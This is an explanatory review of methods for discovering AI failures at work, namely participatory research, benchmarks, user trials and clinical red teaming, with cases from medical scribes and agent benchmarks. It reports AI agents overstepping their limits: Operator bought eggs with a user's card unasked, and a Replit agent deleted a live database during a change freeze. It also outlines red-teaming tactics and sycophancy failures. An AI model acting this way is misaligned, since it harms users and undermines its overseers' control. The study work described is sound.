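# Participatory research with working professionals as a way to discover AI failure modes

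## What counts as an AI failure at work, and five ways of looking for it

In participatory research, the people under study help to set the questions, gather the evidence or interpret it. In studies of artificial intelligence (AI) at work, they are the doctors, bankers, programmers and others who use AI systems in their jobs. One reason to involve them is to find failure modes, which are recurring ways in which an AI system, or the work done with it, goes wrong. Developers and researchers also look for failure modes with benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail). These approaches can reveal different failures, partly because a failure at work may not be visible in anything the AI system writes.

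An AI scribe is a program that listens to a medical consultation, transcribes it and drafts the note or letter that goes on file. In England, a consultant told a patient to seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication, and the scribe's summary left the instruction out. Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, collected the case, and The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* repeats it from a Guardian report. Every sentence in such a summary can be true and read well, and a colleague who wasn't at the consultation has nothing to compare it with. But the summary still failed at its purpose, which was to tell the patient and the family doctor what to do next.

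### Output, interaction and workflow

The most familiar failures are in the system's output. In another of Healthwatch's cases, a test result read "null demyelination". Demyelination is the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis and some other conditions. The scribe dropped the word "null", and the patient heard that they had the damage. Anyone with the original result can catch that error by comparing the two documents. The missing migraine instruction is also an output failure, but a reader can recognise it only if they know what the summary is for.

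Other failures arise between the person and the system, as when a user leaves out a fact that would have changed the answer or treats a tentative answer as firm. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents, which are systems that take actions towards a user's goal. It defines an interaction failure as a breakdown between person and agent that has negative consequences for the people who use or encounter the agent. In one case, a journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it went beyond his request by buying a dozen for about $31 on his card. A radiologist interviewed for *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) wanted software that looks for bleeding in scans to state when image quality, such as slice thickness, limits its performance. Without that caveat, a doctor may give a negative result more weight than it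 deserves, even when the result is correct.

The workflow, meaning the sequence of steps, people, tools and checks through which a job gets done, can also fail even when the output is correct and the user understands it. Suppose a doctor needs six minutes to write a letter, and an AI scribe instantly produces a draft that takes seven minutes to check against the consultation. The clinic is now slower than before, even if every letter is flawless. In *When Does AI Augment Work?*, a white paper from a workshop of academics, companies and regulators, Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026) argue that any account of AI's value at work should include the time spent on verification, unusual cases, rework and recovery. A productivity figure that omits this time can rise just because the effort has shifted to someone else.

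A workflow can also leave people responsible for AI output that they cannot explain. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, describes an Australian patient who read in a specialist's letter that she was microdosing psychedelic mushrooms, and that this might explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. She had never taken them. The urologist apologised and corrected the letter but could not determine exactly how the claim had got in. Wu and colleagues treat this kind of gap as a failure in itself, because naming a responsible person achieves little if that person lacks the information to reconstruct what happened. Lee and colleagues describe a related arrangement, accountability-authority asymmetry, in which workers answer for decisions that the AI system made. For example, a bank employee has to explain why an underwriting system refused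 a loan, without knowing the grounds for the refusal and with little power to correct it.

The division into output, interaction and workflow resembles an earlier one in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), which distinguishes evaluations of capability, human interaction and systemic impact. Systemic impact extends to society at large, while a workflow is small enough for one workplace to observe and change.

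### Work as described and work as done

A single incident can involve all of these, and people then disagree about which to blame. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, describes a healthy London man in his twenties who was invited to a screening for diabetics. An AI-generated summary in his medical record listed type 2 diabetes and probable angina, neither of which he had. It also gave the hospital's address as 456 Care Road, Health City, which anyone could see was wrong without special expertise. The practice required a human to review every document before filing it. A staff member did review this one and spotted the mistake, but then became distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one, which presumably led to the invitation.

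A representative of the health service called this a one-off human error. Another employee of the service told Nolan that such errors are "fairly inevitable" if an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. Both descriptions fit the facts, but the employee's is more useful for preventing a repeat. People who check summaries get distracted and will miss some errors, so prevention has to take into account both the number of bad summaries and the reliability of the check.

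The procedure at that practice was work as described, meaning the job as it appears in manuals, training materials and vendors' diagrams. Work as done is what people do on a given day, including interruptions, shortcuts and private arrangements. The two can differ without anyone hiding it. A crew member at a multinational chain told Lee and colleagues that when someone comes in to check whether staff follow the automated scheduling system, staff follow it for a while afterwards and then go back to what they prefer. A researcher who read the schedule, or visited just after an inspection, would miss how staff work for much of the year. It is also not obvious which version is at fault. The crew member complained about the system, while a supply chain analyst in the same set of interviews complained that colleagues who ignore the system's output break everything for everyone else.

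Work as done rests heavily on tacit knowledge, which practitioners use without having written it down and often cannot state in full. This makes failures hard to list in advance, because each item on the list needs a standard of correctness. Part of that standard exists only as the judgement of experienced staff, who tend to become aware of it when a case looks wrong. Doctors asked what a good summary requires will probably say that it should be accurate and complete, and may not think to mention repeat prescriptions until they see a summary without one. The bankers in Lee and colleagues' study knew that a bankruptcy after a natural disaster or a medical-insurance problem reflects differently on a borrower than other bankruptcies do. The underwriting system gave them few ways to enter that context, and a tester who did not know the distinction would have had no reason to look for the gap.

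Practitioners can miss failures too. Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) cites several patients who noticed errors that a professional had missed, so the patient whom the record describes may be best placed to see a failure. Training can still help, since the patient who caught a misdiagnosis in one summary was also a healthcare professional. Delegating work to AI can also reduce practitioners' knowledge over time. Wu and colleagues argue that junior staff learn to judge outputs by doing high-volume, procedural, checkable tasks, which are also the tasks best suited to delegation to AI. A workplace that delegates them may later have fewer people who can tell what is wrong with the results.

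### The five methods

A benchmark is a set of tasks and a scoring method, both fixed in advance so that others can repeat the test on new models and compare the results. Most benchmarks for generative AI score single, independent questions and answers, as Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) note in *Reality Check*, though some simulate longer dialogues.

Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system fail, usually within a set time and scope. The testers may be security specialists, experts in a subject such as medicine, or members of the public, and software can generate some of the attacks. Testers need rules of engagement and a policy that defines which outputs count as violations.

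In action research, practitioners and researchers together repeatedly change a practice, observe the effect and revise the change. The people who report a problem also try out the remedy.

In ethnographic embedding, a researcher spends a long time in a workplace or working group and observes what people do as well as what they say. The researcher can therefore see workarounds that staff no longer notice and would not think to mention in an interview.

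A co-design workshop is a structured session in which professionals and designers examine cases and shape a system or its rules together. Participants work from memory and from the examples they are shown, so the quality of those examples matters a lot.

The durations in the table are typical ones; individual projects vary widely.

| Method | Who chooses the question | Where researchers observe the system | For how long | What comes out |
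|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The makers of the test | On a computer, away from any workplace | Minutes to days for each run | Scores that allow comparison between models |
| Red teaming | Organisers set the scope; testers choose the attacks | In a test environment | Hours to weeks | Examples of failures, with the inputs that produced them |
| Action research | Practitioners and researchers together | In the job itself, while they change it | Months to years, over several cycles | A revised practice and a record of what each change did |
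| Ethnographic embedding | The researcher at first; events on site then alter the question | In daily work | Months to years | Detailed descriptions of the workflow, its workarounds and its breakdowns |
| Co-design workshop | Organisers choose the theme; participants reshape it | In a meeting room, through cases and prototypes | Hours to a few days | Requirements, draft rules and redesigned prototypes |

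Actual projects mix these approaches. Lee and colleagues followed each of their workplace interviews with a co-design activity, and a hospital could run a red-teaming exercise with its own nurses as testers. A study is participatory to the extent that practitioners help set its research questions or interpret its evidence. Their involvement alone is not enough, since doctors may supply a benchmark's questions but have no say in what its scores mean.

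### Discovering a failure and measuring how often it occurs

Discovering a failure mode means establishing that it can happen and, with luck, how. One well-documented case may be enough. Measuring how often it happens requires counting both the failures and the occasions on which the failure could have occurred, in a sample that resembles ordinary use.

Healthwatch collected both kinds of evidence on AI scribes: 44 stories from a short survey that people chose to answer, and a nationally representative poll of 4,039 adults. The stories reveal particular errors but can't show how common they are, because nobody knows how many people with accurate letters saw no reason to respond. A representative poll can estimate how common something is, but this one's published findings cover awareness, consent, comfort and support, not the accuracy of notes. Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes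 lead to more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians' own note-taking.

A list of failure modes can be more complete than the counts beside it. Wang and colleagues built their 12 categories from 695 incidents in two public databases, and they state that their counts describe the reported record, not how common each failure is in use. They also checked a random sample of 280 records that their search had passed over. Of these, 23 belonged in the study, and all 23 fitted existing categories. If that proportion holds for all 2,775 such records, the search missed about 230 incidents, roughly a quarter of those that belonged in the study. However, the sample came from the same databases, which collect publicly reported harms and controversies, so they are unlikely to include a case such as a clinic losing a minute on every letter.

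Even a careful count of errors needs a stated unit. In *One note in three* (2026), a census of errors in the notes of three AI scribes, one product contributed two notes per consultation, from two templates, while the others contributed one. That product could have more errors in total even if its notes were just as accurate, so a fair comparison needs a rate per note. The number of errors reviewers find also differs from the number of distinct errors, and the census separately estimates how many distinct errors its 618 findings represent.

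Schwartz and colleagues assign red teaming to identifying failures and field testing to determining how far those failures extend into regular use. In field testing, researchers observe people using a system over several sessions under semi-controlled conditions. Benchmarks can supply exact rates, but only for the failures a test was written to cover and only for its mix of tasks. Participatory methods are better for discovering failures. A researcher who spends months with one team may see thousands of uses of a system, but the failure rate in that team may not hold for others, and a rare failure may never occur while anyone is watching.

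Not knowing how often a failure happens matters less when the harm is severe. In one of Wang and colleagues' incidents, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a business's live database during an explicit freeze on changes. A developer has reason to act on that after one occurrence. If an AI scribe occasionally words a sentence clumsily, the developer needs to know how often before deciding whether a fix is worth the side effects.

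## Benchmarks and controlled user trials

A developer needs many cases to measure how often a failure happens, and a benchmark is the cheapest way to get them. Suppose an AI scribe drops a negative, as in the "null demyelination" case, once in every 1,000 letters. If the errors occur independently, a test with 3,000 letters has a 95% chance of containing at least one, while a researcher who sits in on 50 consultations has about a 5% chance of seeing one. The developer can also rerun the same letters after changing the model to see whether the error has become rarer, and a competitor can run them on its own product.

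A fixed test can lead directly to a repair without long observation in a workplace. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that OpenAI built from the work of people in 44 occupations. The researchers found stray black squares in more than half of the PDF files that GPT-5 produced. They then instructed the model to turn its files into images and inspect them before finishing. The squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and experts' preference for the model's work rose by five percentage points.

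### Tests that professionals write

Professionals already write many AI benchmarks. For GDPval, OpenAI chose the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output, and within each sector the five mainly digital occupations with the largest total pay (44 in all). It recruited people with at least four years of experience in these occupations, and 14 on average, to write the tasks. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the expert's finished work, which takes a professional seven hours on average. Several reviewers checked each of the 1,320 tasks, and OpenAI published 220 of them.

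Other experts from the same occupation then grade the work. They see the request and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human, and rank them. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which its work wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score in the 2025 results, at 47.6%. The blinding was imperfect because models have recognisable styles and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

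This method can assess qualities that are hard to put into a rule, such as whether a slide deck looks fit to show a client. It is also slow, because each model needed nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 in all, and a comparison took more than an hour on average. The experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. An automated grader agreed with them almost as often, 66% of the time, but Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders.

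In other benchmarks, a grader marks each answer against a rubric, which is a list of criteria that are often weighted. The score is the points earned divided by the points available. For example, doctors might write a rubric for the letter sent after a migraine consultation. It could give 10 points for telling the patient to request a repeat prescription, 8 for the correct dose, 5 for the diagnosis and 2 for plain language. A letter that meets every criterion except the first would score 15 out of 25, or 60%. If the doctors had not thought of the repeat prescription when they wrote the rubric, the same letter would score 15 out of 15.

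More criteria make such a gap less likely. In its survey of earlier work, *ShellBench* (2026) describes MKA, a benchmark with 14,284 weighted pass/fail criteria for 200 professional tasks, or about 71 per task. But even a long list leaves out its writers' tacit knowledge.

### The Berkeley job-task benchmark

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) aims to test agents on long professional projects without human graders. The project, led from the University of California, Berkeley, has collected 1,490 task instances across 55 fields of computer-based work, with help from more than 250 experts. Experts submit completed projects that took them days or weeks. Reviewers screen each submission, engineers turn it into a runnable test, and a committee of experts checks the reference answer and the scoring.

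The AI agent receives the task description and a virtual computer with the input files and the professional software. When it finishes, a program compares its output with a reference answer that the agent could not see. In most tasks, the output must pass a gate before it is scored. If an agent writes instructions for a cutting machine, for example, the program first checks whether the tool would collide with anything. If it would, the whole score is zero, however accurate the rest of the part would have been. Simple averaging can give a high mark to work that nobody could use.

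In the June 2026 results, the best system, OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-5.5, fully completed 24.0% of the public tasks. The main systems averaged below 1% on the hardest tier. The trade publication PYMNTS reported an earlier, slightly higher figure for the same system under the headline *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026).

That headline soon went out of date. Snorkel AI helps fund the benchmark, and its leaderboard, *Agents' Last Exam*, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 38.2% on nearly the same tasks and at 15.8% on the hardest tier. A later version of the benchmark has 122 public tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra leads it with 47.5%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 46.9%.

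The rise from 24.0% to 47.5% partly reflects a change in the tasks. GPT-6 Astra passed 34.2% of the original tasks and, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, 42.6% of the revised set, so the change added about eight points to that model's score. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable 5.2 by less than one task, and with 122 tasks the standard error of a score is about 4.5 points. Benchmarks of realistic work are usually this small because realistic tasks are expensive to make. Measuring rare errors is one of the best reasons to use a benchmark, but benchmarks of this size are largely unable to do it. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 jobs would probably not show up in 122.

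Running the tests remains cheap. Snorkel AI's estimates of the computing cost of a complete run on the original tasks range from $21 to $4,340. The $21 run, by GPT-6 Luna, passed 25% of the tasks, about the same share as the best system in June.

The software around a model also affects its score. In the June results, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20.4% of tasks inside the coding tool Cursor and 13.2% inside Anthropic's own Claude Code. An employer who looks up a model's score may be buying the model inside a different product, where it gets different results.

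Benchmark failures can also help show how agents work. Sun and colleagues classified the failures of Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and attributed about three quarters to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Agents that lacked specialist knowledge tended to write improvised scripts instead of using the software a professional would use. In an office, this could cause trouble even when the result is right, since a colleague may need to edit the file in the usual program.

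### Typical and consistent performance

An average score also doesn't show how consistently a model performs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly.

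Kelly and colleagues then scored the same models in two other ways. All five scored 100% when one success was enough to count a family as solved, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Which of these figures matters depends on the job. A programmer who can run the code and ask again if it fails can use a model that succeeds only some of the time, but a clinic that produces each letter once and files it needs consistency. Even at 97% accuracy, a clerk who processes 20 documents a day would have only about half of their days free of errors, assuming errors are independent.

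However, these figures do not show how often AI fails in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had answered wrongly in four attempts, so the test contains far more cases that are difficult for AI than a normal day would. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and a worker who deals only in text would see few of those errors.

Small changes of wording have a similar effect. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares 21 models on several standard tests, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The median model failed at least one rewording of 18% of the problems it had solved in the original wording, and solved at least one rewording of 64% of the problems it had failed. A benchmark with a single wording for each question cannot measure this variation, and people at work rarely phrase a request the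 way a test writer would.

### A trial with people in the conversation

The experiments discussed so far did not involve users. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared how models did on a test alone with how people did on it using the same models. The participants were members of the public, not professionals at work, but the design separates a model's knowledge from a user's ability to draw on it.

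Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone falls ill at home, and revised them until all three agreed on the best course of action. The five options ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario. The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each consulted a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Every participant chose a course of action and named the conditions behind the choice, and each group supplied 600 responses.

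When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people with a model, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

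The transcripts show that participants often left out facts the model needed. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Over the whole trial, the models' responses included a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 91% to 99% when the models had the full scenario.

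The second loss came at the end, when participants had to choose from the model's suggestions. A model suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. One participant explained that the AI had seemed confident.

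The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Small differences in wording can also change models' answers to mathematics problems, but the consequences here are more serious.

Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used set of medical licensing questions. The models generally passed, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them. In several cases, a score above 80% corresponded to a success rate below 20% among participants.

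As a cheaper substitute for human participants, the researchers also had GPT-4o play a patient with no medical knowledge. It was given a scenario and consulted each of the three models, for 300 conversations in total. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants did. They also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action in all ten attempts or the wrong one in all ten. Their results only weakly predicted which actions people chose and had no relationship with which conditions people identified. A language model playing a patient probably reports symptoms more completely and in a more orderly way than a person does, which would hide the failure the researchers wanted to reproduce.

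The trial has limits too. The participants were acting out a scenario for £2.25 and were not ill. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had replaced all three models with stronger ones. A newer model may ask better follow-up questions and recover more of the missing facts. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether their users will do better. Finding out would require another trial, which takes far longer than a benchmark run.

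Professionals may show similar losses. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and another in which doctors who used a language model for diagnosis did only marginally better than those who did not. In both studies, the AI system alone did better than the doctors who used it, which suggests that medical training is not enough for doctors to know when to overrule the AI.

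### Are benchmark scores evidence of usefulness?

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, argue that benchmark scores are weak evidence of usefulness because they describe the output and leave out the person who uses it. They define utility as a change in capability:

utility = capability after using the system − capability before

Capability here means a set of separate measures, such as decision quality, safety and what a person remembers, for a particular user, goal and setting. The measured effect depends heavily on the baseline. For example, a programmer might fix six bugs a day before her company buys an AI assistant. A year later, she might fix nine a day with the assistant and five without it. She fixes four more bugs a day than she now could alone, but only three more than before the purchase, because her own skill has declined. A benchmark that measures the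 assistant's code would detect neither the increase in her output nor the decline in her skill.

Mondal and Bhardwaj use 28 cases of AI in use to identify several ways scores mislead. A convenient measure may replace what people care about, as when code passes its tests but contains security holes. People may mistake performance during use for lasting ability, as when students complete more exercises with AI but learn less from them. An average may also hide a group for whom the system works badly.

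The cases show that each of these can happen, but not how often a good score is misleading, because the collection illustrates a gap between scores and results, which successful deployments would not illustrate. Some of the cases also do not involve generative AI. For example, a widely used hospital model for predicting sepsis missed 67% of sepsis cases despite strong results in internal validation. This is good evidence that test results can fail to carry over to a new setting, but weaker evidence about benchmarks for language models.

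Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025) make a related complaint about what researchers choose to measure. For *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, they reviewed 84 papers on AI agents. Of these, 83% included technical measures such as accuracy and speed, 30% included human-centred measures such as trust and fit with the workflow, and 5% included any measurement over time. The percentages are best treated as approximate, since the separate figures for human-centred measures in academic papers (34%) and industry papers (57%) are both higher than the overall 30%. Still, with so few measurements over time, the field has little basis for claims about lasting productivity.

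Some of the people who build benchmarks share these doubts. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five developers of AI safety benchmarks. Those in industry relied on internal red teaming, user logs and user feedback for their own safety decisions, not on published benchmarks. One developer who had published a benchmark did not know whether anyone was using it. Five interviews are too few to generalise from, and safety is harder to score than a spreadsheet, but the doubts carry some weight because the interviewees had good reason to speak well of benchmarks.

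The usual reply to these criticisms is that better benchmarks can replace poor ones. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) proposes that designers cover more kinds of work and skill, make tasks as realistic and complex as real jobs, and score performance in finer detail. Several new benchmarks move in this direction. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), professionals formed teams, took roles such as partner and associate, and carried out whole projects from scratch. They then wrote 480 tasks that an agent must solve using the files from those projects. AutomationBench, another benchmark in the *ShellBench* survey, includes misleading records in its data and company rules that the agent must follow.

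Sun and colleagues also favour benchmarks because, they argue, progress tends to speed up once a field has a widely used test, as happened in computer vision with the image collection ImageNet. If they are right, lawyers and engineers who want better AI tools have reason to help write the tests. Meimandi and colleagues agree that measurement steers development, and therefore worry about what the tests omit.

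More realistic benchmarks answer the criticism that the tasks are artificial, but they do less about the problem in the Bean trial. The scenarios there were plausible, and the models alone could usually name a relevant condition. The failures arose when people used the models, so more realistic tasks would not have exposed them. A designer can add people to the test, but it then becomes a trial, with a trial's cost and delay. Simulated users would keep it cheap, if someone could build ones that forget, misjudge and leave things out as people do. Until then, a high score on a realistic benchmark is good evidence that a model can do the task when it has the right information, but an employer can learn whether staff will get the same result only by watching them use the model.

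### Failures that a fixed task cannot contain

Benchmarks miss some failures because of how designers select the tasks. Sun and colleagues require each task to have an outcome that a program or a clear rubric can check. They give "Design an RPG game with monsters" as an example of an unsuitable task, because nothing objective separates a good design from a bad one. Designers can instead tell an agent to reproduce an existing game, so that a program can compare the result with the original. This rule is sensible for a benchmark, but much professional work resembles the rejected task, and an architect's client, for example, seldom has a finished building to compare the design with.

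The first version of GDPval similarly excluded tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. Its requests also contain the full context, whereas on the job, people often have to work out what the task is. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context, the models did worse. A bank that used an AI system to assess loans would be deploying it under nearly all of the conditions that GDPval excluded.

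A fixed task also needs a settled answer, which professionals do not always have. One developer interviewed by Li and colleagues built a mental health benchmark and found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm. He held several rounds of discussion and annotation to bring them closer to agreement. Another interviewee regarded such disagreement as part of the subject, since ideas of safety differ between people and cultures. Users of a benchmark with a single answer key cannot see where the experts disagreed, but a disagreement between two senior doctors about the same summary may be the first sign that their hospital needs a rule.

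Other failures come from what people do with the output. A benchmark could have counted how many summaries contained errors like the false diabetes diagnosis at the London practice, but not how often a distracted person saves the uncorrected version, because the test doesn't involve anyone using the summaries. For the same reason, a benchmark can't measure how often staff stop checking after months of good results or quietly go back to their old method.

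Once someone has described a failure, a designer can often build part of it into a test. The planted records in AutomationBench are one example, and a rubric for medical letters could now include a line about repeat prescriptions. Kelly and colleagues also started from failures that ordinary users had found. Before writing any questions, they collected posts from X and Reddit in which users shared simple mistakes by newly released models, and sorted them into types. Their benchmark then measured how often 18 models made such mistakes.

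## Red teaming by specialists and by professionals

A benchmark can measure how often a known failure happens, but someone has to discover the failure first. Red teamers try to discover failures by provoking them. Military planners developed the method to test their plans against an imagined enemy, and computer security specialists adapted it to look for ways into networks. Testers of generative AI mostly type requests and judge the responses. Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, list hired experts, outsourced contractors, gig workers and unpaid volunteers among the people who do this work.

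### How an exercise runs

The organisers first settle the scope, meaning which system and version they will test and for what kinds of harm. They then write a threat model, a description of who might cause the harm, what that person wants and what access they have. A bank might plan for a fraudster with a stolen password, and a hospital for a well-meaning doctor who is short of time. The hospital's testers would then type what a hurried doctor might type, and leave out requests that only a criminal would make.

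Next, the organisers recruit testers. They need people who can think of requests that expose failures and people who can recognise a bad answer, and one person may not be able to do both. Testers receive written instructions, often with rules about what they must not do, and a time limit. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and automated methods and found time limits from 30 minutes to two weeks.

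During the session, testers log each request, the full response, and the model's version and settings, because developers struggle to fix a failure they cannot reproduce. Graders then decide which responses break the policy and how serious each one is. The final report lists the failures with the inputs that produced them, and usually includes suggested fixes. Ideally, the testers repeat their attempts after the developers have made changes.

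An exercise like this can find failures that are too rare, or too dependent on malice, to show up in ordinary use. If one conversation in a million contains a particular dangerous request, a log of 100,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of including it. A tester who suspects the weakness can make the request within minutes. In *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), a red teamer describes a team that tested weather-prediction software. The team generated fake disaster reports, then got into the underlying system and paused the sensors linked to it. A forecaster using the software normally would have had no reason to try either.

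Testers choose requests that they expect to cause trouble, so 50 failures in 200 attempts do not mean that a quarter of normal requests go wrong.

### Exercises with clinicians

Some medical exercises assume that users are well-meaning rather than malicious. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop at the Machine Learning for Healthcare conference in August 2024. Its 46 participants, 18 of whom had a clinical background, were told to assume that users meant well and wanted to help their patients. They worked in 12 groups, each with at least one clinician alongside computer scientists or other technical specialists.

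After a warm-up, a clinician in each group described their workflow. The group discussed where a language model might fit into it and wrote requests that a clinician could plausibly make. When a response might harm a patient, the group reported it and reworded the request slightly to see whether the problem went away. The groups had about two hours and could use GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B.

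Participants reported 32 requests that led to potentially harmful responses, and the organisers derived categories from these reports. The largest categories were invented facts and misread images, with six cases each. One participant uploaded the same X-ray of a curved spine twice, labelled as before and after surgery, and GPT-4o described a significant improvement. Five cases involved anchoring, in which the model relied too heavily on a misleading detail. When told to act as a joint-replacement surgeon, GPT-4o favoured a knee replacement for a woman whose symptoms suggested sciatica or an inflamed bursa. Another five cases involved incorrect medical knowledge, and four involved sycophancy, in which the model went along with what the user seemed to want. The remaining categories were omissions, vagueness, errors about rare or complex cases, poor prioritisation and reasoning carried over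 from non-medical text.

Two to four months later, the organisers entered the requests again. On the models where participants had first found the failures, 27 of 37 attempts across the four models produced the same kind of failure. On other models, including a smaller Llama, 62 of 103 attempts produced it. GPT-4o was the most resistant, showing only four of the 14 failures that participants had found on other models. A failure that did not recur may have disappeared in an update, or may occur only on some attempts. The categories are therefore likely to stay useful for longer than the individual requests. The workshop can't show how common any category is, because participants did not record the good answers.

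In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025), 80 participants, including clinicians, students and engineers, wrote 376 prompts meant to be both realistic and difficult. The researchers entered each prompt into late-2023 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 with internet access, and later into GPT-4o from September 2024. Two medically trained reviewers checked each response for problems of safety, privacy, accuracy and bias, and a third settled disagreements.

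They judged 303 of the 1,504 responses (20.1%) inappropriate. GPT-3.5 had the highest rate, at 25.8%, and GPT-4 the lowest, at 16.5%. Chang and colleagues stress that GPT-3.5 responded appropriately to 81 prompts that drew an inappropriate response from at least one newer model. However, their figures also imply that at least one newer model responded appropriately to 85 of the prompts on which GPT-3.5 failed. Each model answered each prompt once, so some changes in both directions are probably due to chance.

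Clinical knowledge helped testers in the exercise recognize errors. One invented patient note mentioned "SCDs", compression devices that help prevent blood clots, but the model stated that the patient was receiving nothing to prevent clots. A tester who did not know the abbreviation might have accepted the answer. Other errors took even experts a long time to find. For example, some references had the right authors, title, journal and year, but the articles did not support the claims they were cited for.

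Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) call their study, *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, red teaming, but it involved no attack. They used 222 plain questions based on common web searches, such as how to treat a baby with a high fever. Fifteen doctors, who did not know which chatbot had written which answer, graded 888 responses. They found problems in 21.6% of the answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 43.2% of those from Llama, and rated 5% to 13% of answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot. These rates are closer to what ordinary use would produce than those of Chang and colleagues, because nobody chose the questions to trip up a model. However, only one doctor graded the answers to each question, and another might have been stricter.

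Draelos and colleagues let the doctors object to anything in an answer. Their paper criticises HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, for penalising only the unsafe advice that doctors had anticipated for each question.

### Automated red teaming

All the models in these medical exercises date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since replaced them with much stronger ones. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models, such as o3, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and uses AI agents as the attackers. The researchers sampled 100 medical exam questions that each model had answered correctly. The agents then altered each question for up to five rounds, using six permitted kinds of change, and stopped if the model gave a wrong answer. The median model ended up wrong on 94% of the questions, and the most robust,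 o4-mini, on 69%. On a set of open-ended HealthBench cases, the six best models failed more than 70% of the time.

These figures do not show that medical AI has become worse since Chang and colleagues reported 20.1%, because an attacker with five tries will succeed more often than an attacker with one. If a model failed a fifth of independent attempts, it would fail at least once in five attempts on 67% of questions. Some of the changes also made the questions harder. The test does show that a correct exam answer can be fragile, which matters because patients add irrelevant details and ask follow-up questions. The models tested are no longer the strongest, and current ones may do better.

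Zhang and colleagues describe three common arguments for automation: it costs less and takes less time, it spares people from disturbing material, and it can extend to many systems. Software can also repeat a test each time a developer changes a model, which may be another reason to automate, since the healthcare workshop's organisers found that some failures had disappeared within months. Pan and colleagues scored more than 100,000 small tasks, far more than a few dozen clinicians could manage in an afternoon.

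But software can apply a standard only if someone has given it one. Zhang and colleagues compare automated red teaming with automated social media moderation, in which filters removed permitted pictures of breastfeeding and Facebook failed to detect hate speech during the crisis in Myanmar. In both cases, the right decision depended on context. An automated grader would have a similar problem with a clinic's unwritten expectations about its letters. In the study by Ren and colleagues, 11 red teamers had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the available ones, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs.

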